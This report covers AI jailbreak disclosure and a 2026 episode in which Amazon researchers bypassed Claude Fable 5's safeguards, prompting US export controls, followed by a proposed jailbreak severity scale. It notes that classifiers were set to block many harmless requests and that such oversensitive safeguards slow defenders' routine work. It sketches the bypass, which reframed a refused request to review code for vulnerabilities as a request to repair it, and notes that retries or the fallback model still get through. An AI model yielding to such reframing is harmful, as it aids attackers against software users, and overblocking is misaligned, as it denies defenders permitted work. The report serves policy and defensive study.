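- **Published rubrics.** An outside expert should be able to tell whether a jailbreak counts as severe. Ideally, a researcher could appeal to an independent judge. A vendor could overrule the judge only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count such cases in its public statistics.
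- **Permanent programs.** Vendors would accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, rather than for a month or two on one product.
- **Regular sharing.** Vendors would exchange jailbreak data and defenses through the Frontier Model Forum and publish how much they use it.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. A researcher who found a jailbreak affecting three vendors would verify their identity and submit it once. The clearinghouse would grade the jailbreak against a standard written with all the leading vendors, and specialists would check whether the answers it produced were dangerous. It would then notify the three vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time and set a limited embargo. Afterward, it would help the researcher publish, pay them from a vendor-financed fund, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occurred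 and how long each vendor took to fix them.

This would solve the problem of the participant who can't warn Google, and it would take the grading away from the company with the most to lose. The statistics might be the most valuable part, because a vendor could no longer hide a slow response. But the clearinghouse would depend on the vendors for money and cooperation. Most vendors gave CERT/CC no public statement about the two jailbreaks of 2025, and a new organization couldn't make them reply either unless a law or contract gave it that power. It would also hold working jailbreaks for every major model, making it an attractive target for thieves.

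In June 2026, Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed that the US government do much of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. They would rate a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it holds up over long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the resulting information is, and how many people could obtain or repeat it. They would also decide when the public could hear about it.

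The government could put more pressure on a silent vendor than a nonprofit could, and it has experts who may already see classified information about weapons. But some researchers would hesitate to hand a working attack to an intelligence agency, especially those outside the United States. Under Hayum's plan, researchers would also still have to wait for permission to publish, from the government instead of the vendor.

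## Claude Fable 5 (2026): a reported jailbreak and a government order

In June 2026 the US government made its own judgment of a jailbreak's danger, although neither it nor the vendors had an agreed way to measure that. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and Amazon researchers soon found a way past some of its safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone that night. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

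Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending important software. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, and classifiers screened its conversations for hacking requests. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

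### How the report reached the government

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, gives the fullest account of how the report reached Anthropic and the government. According to the article, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

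According to this account, Anthropic heard first, but Herrera and Nolan do not say when Amazon notified it. Their sources for the calls were familiar with Amazon, which has an interest in showing that it told the vendor before the government. Three days earlier, their colleague Kahn (2026) had reported in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic seems to have had the report before the order arrived, because it had already asked Katie Moussouris of Luta Security for her opinion of it. Even if Amazon told Anthropic first, Anthropic had about two days at most before the government knew, since Fable 5 had been public only since Tuesday.

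It is also unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Amazon's report may not have been the only cause of the order. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, though Axios doesn't describe what they reported. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had lost some trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organizations to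 an approved list for Mythos access.

### The order of June 12

The two sides disagree about how much warning and explanation Anthropic got that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early in the day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In both sides' accounts, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was minor.

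The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national without government approval, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it.

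Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". He thought it relied on powers not designed for AI systems the public uses over the internet.

Under the order, Anthropic faced losing its product the same day, whereas a vendor in ordinary coordinated disclosure can say it considers a report minor and at worst faces publication when the embargo ends. The letter didn't specify the security concern, so Anthropic had to infer that Amazon's report was probably the reason. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the episode could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. It could also discourage outsiders from reporting flaws to vendors they like, or encourage companies to report flaws in a competitor's model to the government.

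### The dispute over severity

Amazon's report isn't public, and Moussouris believed in mid-June that she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with vulnerabilities already listed in the CVE catalog, as well as new code in which they had deliberately planted weaknesses. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

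A model has to find a weakness before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is vulnerable. Moussouris argues that defenders need this ability every day and that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defense. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She has long criticized broad export controls on security tools and helped renegotiate an international agreement on them.

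Anthropic said on June 12 that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

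If these tests are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about what the technique could have done, because the researchers had tried it on known and planted weaknesses that other models could also find. Someone would have to try the same request on much harder code to learn whether it would make Fable 5 reveal weaknesses that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

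Anthropic also calls everything in the report routine defensive work. But the company's list of what Fable 5 should block includes developing exploits, so at least one answer seems to be one that should have been blocked. That alone doesn't make the answer dangerous, since security researchers routinely write small exploits to prove that a weakness is real.

The government's case is harder to assess because officials gave the press conclusions but no technical evidence. One official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set. Officials were apparently considering what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was judging what one bypass had produced. On the government's view, it doesn't matter that Haiku could produce the same exploit, because the bypass suggested that the safeguards might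 also fail to block something worse. A person familiar with the government's thinking also complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that fixing the flaw or pausing access would have prevented the order.

The White House may have had another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that it acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He couldn't establish how officials had learned of this or which group it was. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was well founded, the order would make more sense, but it would have had much less to do with Amazon's report.

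About 100 security professionals, including people from Nvidia, Google and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, Kahn reported. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organized it. The signers argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that withdrawing them hurt defenders. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how defenders use these models than of how serious this jailbreak was.

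Later evidence gives Anthropic some support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos-class models, a case of distillation (training another model on their answers). But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, and the report describes only selected cases that Anthropic detected.

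### The new classifier

Talks between Anthropic and the government ended on June 16 without an agreement. Ten days later, officials let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. By the time they lifted the controls on both models, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the software notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

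A patient attacker could still get through by trying often enough. Anthropic replies that the answers in these remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help.

The backup model, Opus 4.8, was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. An attacker whose request goes to Opus 4.8 can therefore still get roughly what Amazon's researchers got. The new classifier adds protection only if the same technique could have made Fable 5 do something harder, which Anthropic doubts. From Anthropic's point of view, the fix must have been mainly a way to get the controls lifted.

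Anthropic admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that defenders do this kind of work every day. She expects other American companies to make their safeguards oversensitive too, to avoid export controls of their own.

Anthropic writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had found too weak on June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who didn't call the order a mistake, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's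 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Separately from Amazon's finding, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for breaking new models soon after release, publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the claim. On June 30 the company still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model and that every jailbreak reported so far was minor.

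Both sides could be partly right, because "jailbreak" can mean anything from one forbidden answer to a model with no working safeguards. A few forbidden answers would prove that a bypass exists, but not that it works across a wide range of requests. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on a fixed list of questions, as Anthropic does in its private bounties. By contrast, Anthropic accepted that Amazon's technique worked and disagreed only about how much it mattered.

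### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic used the episode to argue for a common way of rating jailbreaks. In early July it published a draft, which it said it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports the general idea, arguing that when nobody can fully solve a security problem, organizations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first.

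The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores for four things:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
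| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the scores are added together and the total sets a minimum level. Anthropic may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

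Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, and no other tool could have, the capability gain would be high. If the technique worked only on this vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, but Anthropic could still raise the final level because its listed reasons for doing so include a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

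If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero and the result would be CJS-0, because the vulnerability is famous and every scanner detects it. The same answer in 2021 would have given an attacker a way into a great many servers.

The scale also helps show what divided Anthropic and the government. Amazon's technique was easy to use and, after the press coverage, no longer secret. If weaker models can do what it enables, its capability gain is zero and it is rated CJS-0. If it could unlock abilities that only Mythos has, it might reach one of the top levels. The whole dispute would then depend on whether the technique unlocks abilities that weaker models lack, which people with access to the report and the models could test.

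### Problems with the scale

The obvious problem is that a vendor would be grading its own product, and it can gain a lot from a low severity score, as Anthropic's experience that summer showed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have reported jailbreaks to several companies, write that the companies listen but dispute severity and decide for themselves when to release fixes.

Anthropic's rule against lowering a score helps only a little, because it applies after the initial score and the process ends if the vendor puts the capability gain at zero. The public scoring axes offer a stronger check, since a reporter, a rival or a government could score the same jailbreak and compare results. Anthropic has also promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. But other people can check a score only if they can see the jailbreak and use the models involved, and in June hardly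 anyone outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had seen the report.

Another problem is that the baseline moves. Each time a company releases a stronger model, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 gives an attacker less of an advantage, so its score falls. Ten vendors could each rate the same dangerous ability CJS-0 because the other nine offer it too. CVSS, the usual score for software vulnerabilities, doesn't rate a flaw as less severe because another program has a similar one.

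Anthropic could reply that this is the right way to measure the effect of a fix, because blocking an answer that an attacker can get elsewhere protects nobody and inconveniences defenders. That is reasonable for a single vendor deciding what to fix first, but it is a poor guide for a government, which can act on all the vendors at once and may care more about how dangerous the ability is than about who else offers it.

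The baseline also depends on what counts as available. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organization FAR.AI, compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, xAI's weak safeguards make a jailbreak of Fable 5 look less severe. Anthropic's draft measures the gain against "comparable publicly deployed resources", but it's unclear whether that includes a rival model with broken safeguards.

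The discoverability axis creates a problem for disclosure. A jailbreak scores zero while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. Publishing therefore raises the flaw's official severity, and a vendor could cite the higher score as proof that the researcher did harm. A researcher who keeps quiet may get a lower score and a slower fix. The low score is also accurate only if nobody else has found the technique, which a reporter usually can't know.

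In the scale's defense, a public jailbreak is more urgent because attackers can use it that day. The draft also gives the top score on this axis to a technique that is very easy to find, even if nobody has published it, so a plainly worded request like the one in Amazon's report would probably score high from the start. The axis makes more sense as a measure of urgency than of severity. Anthropic could publish one score for the harm a jailbreak makes possible and another for its urgency.

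### A public program and a government clearinghouse

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne program where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. Unlike the company's private bounty for biological jailbreaks, the program does not require a non-disclosure agreement, so a participant who finds that the same technique works on Gemini can warn Google without asking Anthropic first. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and that it would begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

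This is a clear improvement for outsiders, but it doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons. Neither does the draft scale, since its axes compare a jailbreak with hacking tools and hackers' skills.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before release. This might have prevented the confusion of June 12, although a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection.

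The company also promised to take part in a cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse that several federal agencies will run together. Section 2(d) of President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI innovation and security provides for the clearinghouse. The Commerce Department acted ten days after that executive order, and Amazon's finding had reached the administration through phone calls rather than through the clearinghouse.

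The government's clearinghouse has little in common with the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August beyond the name. They proposed an independent clearinghouse open to any researcher, while the government's is for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic mentions it as a place where companies and agencies share information. It could still be useful if agencies that received a jailbreak report from one vendor passed it on to the others. A researcher without a contact at a vendor or in the government would need a separate way to submit reports.

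### From Anthropic's draft to an industry proposal

By November, the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

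The Forum's backing matters because its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic. If they all used one scale, a researcher who reported the same jailbreak to several of them could compare their scores and notice if a company consistently rated its own flaws lower than its rivals did. But the Forum has only proposed the system, and it represents the companies whose models would be scored. A low score also wouldn't have legally prevented the June 12 order, because the Commerce Department based it on national security powers that don't depend on any rating.
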